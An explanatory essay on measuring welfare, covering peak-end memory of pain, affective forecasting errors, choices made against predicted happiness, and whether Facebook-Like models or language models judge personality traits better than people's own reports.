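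The theory is also neutral about time, so an hour of a given feeling counts the same whenever it happens. Many economists think it can be rational to give later outcomes less weight. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the present looms large for someone making a decision now, but total utility doesn't have to be assessed from any particular date. Mitrouchev objects that a man whose feelings rate −2 on his way to work and 7 when he plays with his cat in the evening may reasonably care more about his evenings. Mitrouchev also gives the best reply, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagines someone who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and so chooses an agonizing operation on a Tuesday over a much milder one on the Wednesday. The fact that it will be Tuesday seems to be no reason for that choice. The cat owner is more sensible because he cares about what he does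 in the evening, not about the hour. His case may show that feelings aren't all that matters to him, but it gives no reason to put extra weight on evening feelings.

### More pain and a milder memory

Suppose a pain of 8 out of 10 lasts for 60 seconds. If every point on the scale counts equally, the total is 8 × 60 = 480. Another 30 seconds at 6 adds 180, bringing the total to 660. But people don't seem to judge past episodes by their totals. Kahneman and several collaborators found that people later judge a short episode by the average of its worst moment and its end (the peak-end rule), and give little weight to how long it lasted (duration neglect).

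| | Short episode | Long episode |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | 8 for 60 seconds | 8 for 60 seconds, then 6 for 30 seconds |
| Total | 480 | 660 |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 7 |
| Average of all moments | 8 | 7.3 |

Under the peak-end rule, a person will remember the longer episode as milder, even though it was worse. Someone who averages all the moments will too, so a preference for the longer episode can't by itself show which kind of average people use.

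Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, 1993) tried this with cold water on 32 male students at the University of California. In the short trial, a student held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the experimenter, without telling him, warmed the water to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students had the long trial first. They all expected a third trial, and the experimenter asked which of the first two they would rather repeat.

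Of the 32 participants, 22 (69%) chose the long trial. So did 24 of 37 people in a replication without the meter that the first group had used to rate their discomfort during the trials. Across the two groups, two-thirds chose the trial with more pain. About half would have chosen it if they had picked at random, and nobody who was trying to minimize pain should have.

The choices followed what each student had felt at the end. Twenty-one students reported that their discomfort fell by at least 2 points on a scale of 0 to 14 as the water warmed, and 17 of them chose the long trial. Of the 11 who had noticed little or no improvement, 5 chose it. Most students could say which trial had lasted longer, but this had little to do with their choice. One, on comparing the durations, muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". The students picked the trial they remembered as less uncomfortable,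 and on average they remembered this wrongly.

The first two axioms, without separability, are enough to show that the long trial was no better. Adding 30 neutral seconds to the short trial would leave its total unchanged, and making those seconds painful can't improve it. Discounting later moments wouldn't change the conclusion, as long as they still count for something. A critic would have to reject the second axiom and hold that a gentler ending makes the earlier pain less bad. A good last chapter might redeem a slow novel in this way, but the idea is less plausible for the pain of a hand in cold water.

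Mitrouchev argues that nobody can call a choice a mistake without knowing what the person would have chosen with better memory or foresight. Kahneman and colleagues report some evidence about this for the cold-water trials. People who compared written descriptions of a short and a long trial side by side almost always picked the short one, and all the students took their hands out of the water as soon as they could. So even a theorist who defines welfare by informed preferences can say that these students chose badly, because they wanted less pain and were wrong about which trial had less, much as the pedestrian was wrong about the traffic.

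An experiment using noise instead of cold water found the same result. People heard an unpleasant noise for ten seconds at 78 decibels, and the same ten seconds followed by four quieter seconds at 66 decibels. They tended to choose the longer version when asked which to hear again, and they didn't learn to avoid it over a series of ten decisions.

### Colonoscopies

Memories of pain matter to doctors because patients who remember a procedure as awful may not come back for the next one. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman asked 154 patients in Toronto to rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. Kahneman and colleagues report that the average of peak and end pain correlated at 0.67 with the patients' later rating of their total pain, while duration correlated at 0.03. The doctors also neglected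 duration when they judged how much each patient had suffered, so asking an onlooker would not have corrected the problem.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) then reported a randomized trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the colonoscope in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which is uncomfortable but less painful than the earlier part of the procedure. The patients didn't know which version they had. Those who had the extended version rated the pain of their final minutes at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for the others, and later rated the discomfort of the whole procedure at 4.4 rather than 4.9.

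No patient in this trial experienced both versions or chose between them, so it doesn't prove that patients prefer more pain, as people sometimes claim. The two groups may not have differed in total pain. Multiplying average pain by average length gives about 99 for the usual procedure and 97 for the extended one, because the extended version lasted less than a minute longer on average and those patients reported slightly less pain earlier on. The trial does show that a gentler ending can improve patients' memory of the procedure. Over the next five years or so, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the others returned for another colonoscopy. This difference was statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' history, their reasons for the procedure and its findings.

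Improving memories in this way raises a question about consent. Kahneman and colleagues expected that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to remember the procedure as less unpleasant, but that most who had tried both versions would ask for the longer one. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, treats this as a moral problem for doctors, while Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, thinks there is no serious dilemma. If an extra minute brought more people back for cancer screening, a doctor could defend it without deciding whether memory matters more than experience, but the evidence that it does so is weak.

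### How general is the pattern?

In a meta-analysis of research on remembered episodes, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effects of an episode's duration or beginning. The effect also holds for pleasant episodes. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed people film clips, some of them pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, in versions of about 45 seconds and about two minutes. The length made almost no difference to how much pleasure people later said a clip had given them.

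The evidence that people neglect duration is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. In the colonoscopy trial, remembered discomfort correlated at 0.44 with pain at the worst moment, 0.33 with pain in the last few minutes and 0.56 with average pain, but only 0.10 with duration. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports a similar result for a demanding mental task, in which the average, the peak and the end each helped to predict what people remembered, but the total did not. People seem to average their experience in some way when they should add it up.

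Most of these episodes lasted minutes, and *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews evidence that the pattern changes over longer periods. The best predictor of how people evaluate a whole day is the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, and the end of the day hardly matters. The influence of peaks and ends also fades within about three to seven weeks, as people rely more on what they know about that kind of event. So the cold-water result is a poor guide to how people will remember a year in a job.

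### Predicting feelings

People choosing an option for the first time have no memory of it to rely on, so they have to predict how it will feel. Psychologists call this affective forecasting. The best-known error in these predictions is the impact bias, a tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect one's feelings.

Choices depart from later experience partly because people forget they will adapt. Kahneman and colleagues cite a 1978 study of accident victims and lottery winners, and note that most people are surprised to learn that paraplegics aren't always miserable and lottery winners aren't especially happy. They suggest that people imagine the day of the accident or the win and judge the years that follow by that day.

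In a 2003 study, Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert used a college housing lottery, which assigned students to houses by chance, to test how well the students predicted their own happiness. The students expected to be much happier in a house they liked than in one they didn't, but a year later the two groups were about equally happy. If the houses really made so little difference, it would be a mistake for a student to give up something valuable, such as living with friends, to get into a preferred house.

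In 2012, Linda Levine and colleagues argued that much of this error comes from how researchers ask their questions. As Patel and Urry summarize the finding in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024), people's forecasts were fairly accurate when researchers later asked how they felt about the event, but not when researchers asked how they felt in general. A voter who predicts that she will be miserable if her candidate loses may mean miserable about the election. If a researcher asks her a week later how happy she is, she may answer with her new job in mind. Wilson and Gilbert defended the impact bias in reply, and *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* describes it as still debated.

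The dispute depends partly on what people think they are forecasting. If the voter was forecasting only her feelings about the election, she made no error. But asking her about the election a week later reminds her of it, so her answer may overstate how much it has been bothering her. And if she is deciding how much of her autumn to give to the campaign, she needs to know how a defeat would affect her life in general, which depends on how often she will think about it and how bad she will feel when she does. *Using emotion to guide decisions* found that people forecast the intensity of their emotions more accurately than their frequency or duration. So even if Levine's finding is right, the voter could still overestimate how much a defeat would affect her life.

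### Meals and ordinary days

People should be better at predicting how much they will enjoy experiences they have often had. In *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, Villinger, Wahl and colleagues (2020) asked 73 people how much they expected to enjoy their food over the coming weeks. The participants then rated each meal and snack for two weeks, 2,898 in all. The forecasts averaged 79.9 out of 100 and the ratings 80.8, so people did not, on average, overestimate their enjoyment.

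Villinger and colleagues still conclude that the forecasts were biased, because a person's forecast typically differed from their rating of a given meal by 15.8 points. But each person made only one forecast, which the researchers compared with every meal separately. Even someone who predicted her own average perfectly would have been wrong about meals that were better or worse than usual. A rough calculation from how much the ratings varied suggests that she would have missed by nearly 10 points, so well over half of the 15.8-point gap may come from variation between meals rather than forecasting error.

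People can more easily tell how much they like something now than how that liking will change. Kahneman and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which people couldn't predict how their taste for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or a piece of music would change over a week of eating or hearing it repeatedly.

Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, studied ordinary days. For a week, 209 people in Australia forecast each evening how they would feel the next day, reported their feelings up to nine times during that day, and at the end of it rated how they had felt overall. The averages, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

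| | Forecast the evening before | Felt during the day | Recalled that night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | 46.6 | 43.4 | 44.6 |
| Negative feelings | 29.5 | 23.7 | 29.5 |

People expected slightly more pleasure and noticeably more unpleasantness than they went on to feel. They did worse when forecasting their negative feelings for the week as a whole. The direction of the error varies between people. In *Divergent directions of bias*, younger adults overestimated their future positive emotions, while older adults underestimated them.

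When people choose between options, as with Ruth's films, ranking them correctly matters more than predicting exactly how good each will feel. An earlier meta-analysis, which Patel and Urry also discuss, found that people are poor at forecasting the level of their feelings, but that their forecasts and feelings rise and fall together. Moeck and colleagues found the same, though the link was weak from one day to the next. When people forecast 10 points more positive feeling than their usual level, they felt only about 2.6 points more the next day. Some of this shortfall will be random error in the ratings, but people who acted on such forecasts would often put too much effort into making a day slightly better.

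The figures for negative feelings in the table may explain why people don't learn to forecast better. The average forecast was almost 6 points above what people felt but matched what they recalled that night, so anyone who checked the forecast against memory would have thought it was about right. *The hedonic expectancy gap* cites further evidence that experience often fails to correct people's expectations, partly because they remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were.

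None of this evidence shows how often people choose the worse of two options. Kahneman and his collaborators designed the cold-water trials so that memory and experience would conflict, whereas a bad restaurant is usually unpleasant both to eat in and to remember. Kahneman and colleagues expected people to come close to maximizing experienced utility in many situations and to fail badly in others. Mitrouchev thinks there is little evidence that choices generally diverge from experience, and cites a 2017 comparison of British households in which most people's decisions were consistent with maximizing their own reported well-being. This is some evidence that ordinary choices match experience, but it is weaker than it appears. People also rely on memory when they report their well-being in a survey, so their answers could agree with their choices because both contain the same mistakes.

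## Is it a mistake to choose against one's own happiness?

The students who chose the longer cold-water trial made a mistake because they wanted less pain but chose more. But suppose Ruth skips the comedy to watch a harrowing film about a war her grandfather fought in, knowing she will enjoy it less. She hasn't misremembered or mispredicted anything. If her welfare is how happy she feels, she has still picked the film that is worse for her. Anyone who treats choices as evidence therefore has to say what they are evidence of, and happiness is only one possible answer.

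### Jobs, colleges and an apple

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) presented hypothetical choices to 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 633 students at Cornell University, and a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. One choice was between a job that pays $80,000 and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and a job that pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and leaves time for only about six. Most participants said both which option they thought they would choose and which would give them a happier or more satisfying life.

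The two answers matched 83% of the time on average. When they didn't match, they usually differed in the same direction. These are the students' answers to five of the ten scenarios they saw, leaving out anyone who expected to be equally happy either way:

| Choice | Answers matched | Chose the first, expected to be happier with the second | Chose the second, expected to be happier with the first |
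|---|---|---|---|
| An orange or an apple | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Saving the airfare or going home for Thanksgiving | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| A highly selective college or a more sociable one | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| More pay or more sleep | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| A boring internship that helps a career or an interesting one | 62% | 35% | 3% |

If people had just been equally careless with both questions, the last two columns would be about the same, as they are for the fruit. But in all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, across the Denver and Cornell samples, people favoured that option more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

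Asking the same person both questions may have exaggerated the gap, because it draws attention to the contrast. Benjamin and colleagues checked this by asking some people only one of the questions. The share who chose an option then differed from the share who expected to be happier with it by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 10.8 points when the same people answered both. But a single scenario misses people who would choose against their predicted happiness only if the trade-off were different. Some of the Denver patients chose three times between a career with a lasting legacy and a career with a higher income, with a different income each time. About 12% went against their predicted happiness at any given income, but 22% did so at least once.

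### What the reversals can't be

The forecasting errors described in the last section can't explain these reversals, because a bad forecast affects both answers. A student who wrongly expects the boring internship to make her happier will say so and also choose it, so her answers will match. They can differ only if something besides her forecast affects her choice. The 83% is therefore evidence only that people choose what they think will make them happy, and they may be wrong.

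Weakness of will is another possible explanation. Many participants also said which option they would *want* themselves to choose, and this differed from their predicted choice in 28% of cases. But when the researchers used these answers in place of the predicted choices, happiness still wasn't the only thing that mattered. Only 7% of students said that any reversals they had made were mistakes, although 23% thought they would regret them.

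To find out what else mattered, Benjamin and colleagues had the students compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. Among students who expected to be equally happy with two options, those who expected a greater sense of purpose from one were more likely to choose it. The same was true, less strongly, of control over their lives, their family's happiness and their social status. Students' own happiness was still by far the best single predictor, explaining 38% of the variation in choices. Adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41%. For the internships, however, happiness explained just 24%, and the other aspects raised this to 37%. Happiness therefore predicted choices between pieces of fruit well, but was much worse at predicting the decisions that students considered important.

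### Ranking hospitals

Hypothetical choices have no real consequences, so in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), Benjamin and the same three colleagues studied how American medical students choose a residency, the final three to seven years of their training. Students rank the programmes that interviewed them, and an algorithm matches students to programmes in a way that gives nearly all students a reason to rank honestly. The researchers surveyed 561 students after the deadline for submitting rankings but before the results were announced. The students reported their top four programmes and rated each from 1 to 100 for how happy they expected to be on a typical day there, and for features such as prestige and social life.

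The researchers then estimated how strongly each feature was associated with the students' rankings and with their expected happiness. In their statistical model, if two programmes differ only in that one scores 20 points higher on some feature, the chance that a student ranks it above the other is

*p = e^(0.2β) / (1 + e^(0.2β))*

where *β* is the estimated weight of the feature. For prestige, *β* is 2.5 in the students' choices and 0.0 in their expected happiness, which gives chances of 62% and 50%. The other rows below apply the same formula to the published weights.

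| Feature on which one programme scores 20 points higher | Chance of choosing it | Chance of expecting to be happier there |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 62% | 50% |
| Career prospects | 65% | 54% |
| Appeal to the student's partner | 63% | 52% |
| Social life | 58% | 66% |

To check whether the students were accepting a few hard years in return for happiness later, the researchers also asked how happy they expected to be in the first ten years of their careers, in the rest of their careers and in retirement. They combined the answers for all four periods, using whatever weights best predicted the students' choices. Prestige still counted for much more in the choices than in this measure of expected lifetime happiness.

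Only about 18% of the students contacted completed the survey, so the exact figures may not hold for other medical students. But the direction of the result is hard to dismiss, because the students had just submitted their rankings and, if anything, would have been tempted to make their happiness ratings match them.

### Giving up happiness for what?

A student who knowingly gives up happiness may be getting something else that is good for her, such as a sense of purpose. Or she may be pursuing an aim other than her own good, such as making her parents proud. In the first case, a measure of happiness leaves out part of her welfare. In the second, her welfare could still consist only of happiness, but her choice is poor evidence of it because it doesn't meet Hausman's condition that the chooser be trying to benefit herself.

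Purpose and control fit the first interpretation best, family happiness fits the second, and status could fit either. When the Cornell students explained their reversals, many mentioned trading their own happiness against that of family and friends, and others mentioned giving up short-lived happiness for goals such as a successful career. Among the medical students, 17% said the ranking they submitted was not their true order of preference, and most of those who explained why cited family or location. The surveys can't separate the interpretations any further, because a student who cares about her family for their sake would give the same answers as one who thinks a happy family makes her own life better.

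A third possibility is that the reversals are mistakes. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his collaborators argue that people put too much weight on things that seem rational to care about, such as a bigger payoff, and too little on how they expect to feel. That may well be true of someone who takes an extra $60,000 a year and never finds a use for it. But calling every reversal a mistake assumes that the person should have been aiming at happiness, which is the point in dispute.

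### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a thought experiment that removes most of these complications. A machine can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life. You would think you were writing a great novel or making friends, but you would be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Your forecast can't be wrong, because the machine guarantees the experiences. Nobody needs you to stay outside, because everyone else can plug in too. Most people still don't want to plug in. Nozick thought they were right, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

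If refusing is good for the person who refuses, then something besides experience is good for people, and the students who chose purpose over happiness may have chosen well. Hedonists have several replies.

The simplest reply is that people distrust the machine. They worry that it will break down or that its operators will lose interest, even if the story rules this out. A related reply is that they are attached to the life they have. In a 2010 paper, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along. Many chose to stay, which they shouldn't have done if contact with reality mattered most to them. Familiarity seems to influence more ordinary trade-offs too. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,000 people in the UK and the US to choose between being happy and being physically healthy. Happier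 people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people to choose healthy ones. This may be because they know the value of what they have, or just because they are used to it.

These replies weaken the evidence from people's refusals, but they don't help with a different version of the case, in which two women's lives feel exactly the same from the inside. One woman's husband and friends love her, while the other's despise her and hide it perfectly until she dies. Nobody has to leave a familiar life or trust a machine. Most of us still think the first woman's life went better for her, but a hedonist has to say that the two lives went equally well.

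The hedonist's best answer is to explain why we would think so even if it were false. People who care about real friends and real achievements usually end up happier than people who chase pleasure directly, so we learn to value these things for themselves, even in imaginary cases where they bring no pleasure. This is psychologically plausible, but we can also explain why people came to value pleasure, which helped our ancestors to eat and reproduce, and hedonists don't think that explanation gives us a reason to stop valuing it. So the first interpretation is still tenable, though the thought experiment doesn't prove it. Anyone who accepts that choices can be mistaken has to allow that refusing the machine could be a mistake.

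### When choosing is itself unpleasant

People's feelings about choosing create another problem for measuring welfare by either happiness or choice. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, describe a woman who must divide some money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally because she would feel responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. But she very much wishes someone else would decide and give her everything. Her choices can't reveal this wish, because if she could hand the decision to someone certain to give her all the money, she would feel just as responsible for the outcome.

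The difficulty arises whenever a person's welfare *U(X, x)* depends on both the option she picks, *x*, and the set of options she had, *X*. Adding any amount *W(X)* that depends only on the set changes her welfare but not her best choice from that set, because *W(X)* is the same whichever option she picks. An observer who sees only her choices therefore cannot learn whether having to choose made her better or worse off.

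Asking how happy she is would capture her feelings about choosing, but Bernheim and colleagues think the answer combines her feelings in an arbitrary way. Suppose that, on scales where higher is better, a man is at 3 for hunger and 6 for tiredness. If he says his happiness is 4, he has given hunger twice the weight of tiredness. If he says his satisfaction is 5, he has given tiredness twice the weight of hunger. The weights differ because he takes the two words to mean different things, and neither set necessarily reflects how much he minds being hungry or tired.

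Their solution uses both choices and reported feelings. In an online experiment, participants divided small sums with a stranger, for example by choosing whether to split $4 equally or keep it all. In other rounds, a computer imposed the same divisions. Each time, participants rated seven feelings, including guilt, pride, happiness and overall satisfaction. The researchers used participants' choices to estimate how much weight each feeling carried, then used those weights to put a dollar value on the feelings people reported when the computer decided.

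Participants were better off when the computer decided. The benefit averaged $1.03 for the selfish divisions and $0.37 for the fairer ones. A planner who copied people's own choices would therefore overestimate, by about 80 cents on average, how much better the fairer division was for them when somebody else imposed it. Happiness ratings were also an incomplete guide, because between options they rated equally for happiness and satisfaction, participants still tended to avoid the one that came with more guilt and a greater sense of unfairness.

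The study of AI and human conversation partners left open whether choosing improves an experience, and this finding complicates the question. Here, choosing made the same outcome feel worse, presumably because keeping all the money is embarrassing, but it may not do so elsewhere. In a separate survey, Bernheim and colleagues found that people expected to benefit more from measures such as regular reminders about important decisions if taking part was voluntary.

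The dollar figures also depend on the assumption that people ultimately care only about their own states of mind. Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge that Nozick's machine calls this assumption into question. Some participants may have shared only because they wanted the stranger to have some money. The method would classify this concern as a dislike of guilt, and so rate these participants as better off when the computer kept everything for them, since they no longer felt guilty. That is correct if their welfare consists of how they feel, but avoiding guilt wasn't what they were trying to achieve.

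### One person's 70 is another person's 80

Even someone who is sure that welfare is happiness has to measure it, usually by asking people for a number. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) studied how differently people use these numbers. They asked 3,358 people online to rate their lives from 0 to 100, along with things that were the same for everyone, such as how dark a circle was. If one person rates a circle 70 and another rates the same circle 80, they are probably using the scale differently.

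People's answers to these calibration questions differed in a simple way, which the researchers describe with two numbers for each person:

*answer = shift + stretch × average person's answer*

Someone with a high shift gives higher numbers to everything, and someone with a high stretch spreads their answers over more of the scale. Suppose a concert raises Ruth's happiness rating from 50 to 60 and her brother's from 50 to 70. If his stretch is twice hers, they may have enjoyed it equally, and his larger increase would not be a good reason for a planner with one ticket to give it to him.

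People who rated the circles and other calibration items higher also tended to rate their own lives higher. Correcting for scale use and random error reduced the variation in well-being between people by more than half. The links between life satisfaction and demographic characteristics stayed much the same, but several of the links with anxiety changed. As a check, the researchers had people rate their height from 0 to 100, and the corrected ratings matched their height in ordinary units more closely than the raw ones did.

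The correction is only partial, because about three-fifths of the differences in scale use are common to all kinds of question. The rest are specific to a topic, so asking people to judge circles can't reveal them. Some people also don't use the whole scale. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that this habit is related to education and, less strongly, to income, and that it has led researchers to underestimate how much extra income adds to life satisfaction. It also helps explain why education has seemed to add little to life satisfaction, or even reduce it.

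The steps on a scale may also be unequal, a worry that came up with the pain ratings. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) reports experiments in which people's use of the scale departed only mildly from equal steps, then tests how much such departures would matter to more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers. They rarely changed whether something was found to raise or lower well-being, but often changed how much it mattered compared with something else. So we can usually trust survey evidence that unemployment makes people less happy, but we should be more careful when surveys are used to put a price on it.

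None of this undermines the reversals among the students, because each student compared two options for herself, and shifting or stretching her scale can't change which one she rates higher. Differences in how people use the scale matter much more when someone compares people with one another, or trains a model on thousands of people's ratings as if a 70 always meant the same thing.

### What a perfect forecast would miss

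Suppose all these problems were solved, and a model could predict exactly how happy any option would make a person feel. It predicts that a student would be happier in the interesting internship. She already expected this, so the prediction corrects no error in her forecast, and she still wants the other internship because it would let her support her parents sooner. Recommending the interesting one anyway would assume either that supporting her parents is no part of her own good or that she should put her own good first, and the model's perfect accuracy about her feelings is not evidence for either assumption.

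One response is to predict more than happiness. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues collected over a million stated choices between combinations of 126 aspects of well-being to estimate how much weight people give to each. A model could use those weights to value purpose, health or family alongside happiness. But the weights come from what people say they would choose, so if people care too much about status, the model will give it too much weight.

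For many everyday decisions, the omission hardly matters. When the students chose between an apple and an orange, almost nothing but their happiness was at stake, and the same is true of Ruth's choice of film on most evenings. A model that perfectly predicted what she would enjoy would rarely recommend the wrong film, but it would do so on the evening she wanted to watch one about her grandfather's war.

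## Can an algorithm judge a person's traits better than the person's own report?

A model that perfectly predicts what Ruth will enjoy is imaginary, but since 2015 people have cited a study of Facebook users as evidence that software can already judge us more accurately than our friends can. The study's software predicted personality traits, meaning how a person tends to think, feel and behave. Traits are a useful place to start because people who hold either reading of preference can agree about them. Preferring to be outgoing doesn't make Ruth outgoing, so her report that she is outgoing may be wrong, and software could in principle make a more accurate prediction.

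### Facebook Likes

In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell studied 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item questionnaire measuring the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low moods). The researchers also knew which pages each volunteer had "Liked" on Facebook. They fitted a statistical model that gave every page a weight for each trait, then tested it on volunteers whose scores they had left out of the fitting. For example, people who scored high on openness tended to Like Salvador Dalí, meditation and TED talks.

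For 17,622 of the volunteers, a Facebook friend also filled in a questionnaire describing them. The model's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.49 for the friends' descriptions. The model did better with more Likes. According to a Stanford summary, it needed 10 Likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse, and the average user had about 227. The comparison figures for colleagues, relatives and spouses came from an earlier meta-analysis rather than from these volunteers.

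The comparison was not quite fair to the friends. They answered only 10 questions, and a short questionnaire contains more random error than a long one, which tends to lower its correlation with other measures. The researchers had also fitted the model to tens of thousands of people's self-ratings, while nobody had shown the friends how people with various habits tend to rate themselves.

Even taken at face value, the difference is small. In *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?*, written for Hogan Assessments, a company that sells personality tests, one of the paper's reviewers converts the two correlations into percentages. The reviewer says that if you rate yourself above the median on a trait, the model will guess this correctly 78% of the time and a friend 74.5% of the time. Both figures are too high. If scores follow a bell curve, they should be about 69%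 and 66%. The same reviewer notes that the friends and the model mostly picked up on different parts of the volunteers' self-ratings, so combining their judgments would predict those ratings better than using either alone.

### Scoring the model by what people say

All these figures measure accuracy against the volunteers' own questionnaire scores. So the headline result shows that the model predicted what people say about themselves better than their friends did. It could not have shown that the model was more accurate than the people themselves, just as no model could beat Ruth when her own choices were the criterion.

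Youyou and colleagues also made a comparison that doesn't have this problem. They used trait scores from the model, the friends and the volunteers themselves to predict 13 other things about the volunteers, including their life satisfaction, political views and physical health. The model's scores predicted all of them better than the friends' scores did, except life satisfaction. They predicted four better than the volunteers' own scores did: activity on Facebook, size of social network, substance use and field of study.

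Two of those four are weak tests of self-knowledge, because Facebook use and number of Facebook friends are closely related to the Likes that went into the model. The results for substance use and field of study are more impressive. Most of the 13 measures were themselves self-reports, which should have given people's self-ratings an advantage, because each person brought the same habits of answering to both questionnaires.

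But a score can predict an outcome well without being a better measure of the trait. The model's openness score is a weighted sum of Likes, so it may reflect a person's interests, age or circle of friends as well as their openness. Suppose art students Like Dalí more often than equally open-minded engineers do. The model will wrongly rate the art students as more open, and this error will help it predict who studies art.

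### When a model could beat a self-report

We can work out what result would show that a model tracks a trait better than the person does. Let *T* be the person's true level of the trait and *S* their self-report, and suppose that the self-report contains only random error:

*S = T + e*

The reliability of the self-report, *ρ*, is the share of its variation that comes from *T*. It follows that the self-report correlates with the true trait at √*ρ*. Now let *M* be the model's score, and suppose the model's errors have nothing to do with *e*. The model's score can then be related to the self-report only through the trait, so

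*corr(M, S) = corr(M, T) × √ρ*

If *r* is the correlation we observe between the model and the self-report, the model's correlation with the true trait is *r* / √*ρ*. The model tracks the trait better than the self-report does when *r* / √*ρ* is greater than √*ρ*, or more simply when

*r > ρ*

The Facebook model had an *r* of 0.56. If the reliability of a 100-item questionnaire is 0.80, which is an assumption but a reasonable one, then the model correlates with the true trait at 0.56 / √0.80, or about 0.63. The self-report correlates with it at √0.80, or about 0.89. The result depends on the reliability as follows:

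| Reliability of the self-report | Self-report's correlation with the trait | Model's correlation with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

So the model would be as accurate as the volunteers' self-reports only if 44% of the variation in the volunteers' scores were random error. That much error would be high for a ten-item questionnaire, let alone one with 100 items.

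In other words, the model passes the test if it predicts people's answers to a questionnaire better than their own answers on another day do. This is because, when people fill in the same questionnaire twice and the random errors are unrelated, their two sets of scores correlate at *ρ*. The test also applies to other things that people report about themselves with random error, such as how much they expect to enjoy a film.

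A model can pass even if its developers trained it only on self-reports. Some volunteers will score themselves too high on extraversion and others too low, but across thousands of people who Like the same page, the random errors largely cancel out. The weight the model learns for that page can therefore be much more accurate than any single self-report behind it.

### Biases the model inherits

Errors that people share don't cancel out when a model is trained on many people's self-ratings. Suppose some people like to think of themselves as cultured, so they overrate their own openness and Like Dalí. The model will learn that Liking Dalí goes with a high openness score, but the self-ratings don't show how much of that score is openness and how much is vanity. When the model then overrates the next person who Likes Dalí, it makes the same error as that person. This breaks the assumption that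 the model's errors are unrelated to the person's.

The test can then give the wrong answer. Suppose 50% of the variation in people's self-reports comes from the true trait, 30% from a stable bias unrelated to the trait, and 20% from random error. Giving the questionnaire twice would show a reliability of 0.80, because people repeat their biases along with the truth. Suppose also that the bias shows more clearly on Facebook than the trait does, so the model's score gives the bias twice as much weight as the trait. The score's correlation with the self-report is 0.84, so the model passes the test. But the score's correlation with the true trait is only 0.54, compared with 0.71 for the self-report.

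These numbers are made up. In a milder case, where the model gave the trait and the bias the same weight as people do and only removed the random error, it would correlate with the trait at 0.79 and still be more accurate than the self-report. But nobody could use the self-reports to tell the two cases apart, since both models would look better than the person by the same test.

Youyou and colleagues made two sets of predictions from separate halves of each person's Likes. The two sets correlated at 0.62, whereas two friends of the same person agreed at only 0.38. Either less random error or a shared bias would produce this higher agreement, so it doesn't settle whether the algorithm judges traits better than the person's own report.

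The reviewer who wrote for Hogan Assessments objects to the study on related grounds. People choose which pages to like, partly to show who they are. The model may therefore have linked one kind of self-description to another, without revealing anything about the person that they hadn't in effect already said.

### Language models that read diaries

Large language models can score personality without any training on people's questionnaires. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models, including ChatGPT and Claude, transcripts of more than 160 people talking. People in one sample had said whatever came into their heads, and those in the other had kept daily video diaries. The models' Big Five scores agreed with the people's own ratings about as well as ratings by friends and family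 usually do, or better. Averaging the scores from different models gave the best agreement, presumably because each model made some errors that the others didn't.

The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, which announced the study, opens by suggesting that AI may understand a person better than close family and friends, but later acknowledges that the study did not test the models against anyone's friends or family. The comparison used levels of agreement from other research. In the Facebook study that level was 0.49, so a language model could comfortably exceed it and still fall well short of a questionnaire's reliability.

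Nobody fitted these models to the participants' ratings, so they had less opportunity to learn the biases that people bring to a particular questionnaire. Their judgments probably still reflected some of these biases. A man who wrongly thinks of himself as hard-working is likely to say so in his diary as well as on the form. The researchers also asked the models to answer the personality questions as each person would, so even if the diary showed that the man was lazy, the best answer would have been to rate him as hard-working.

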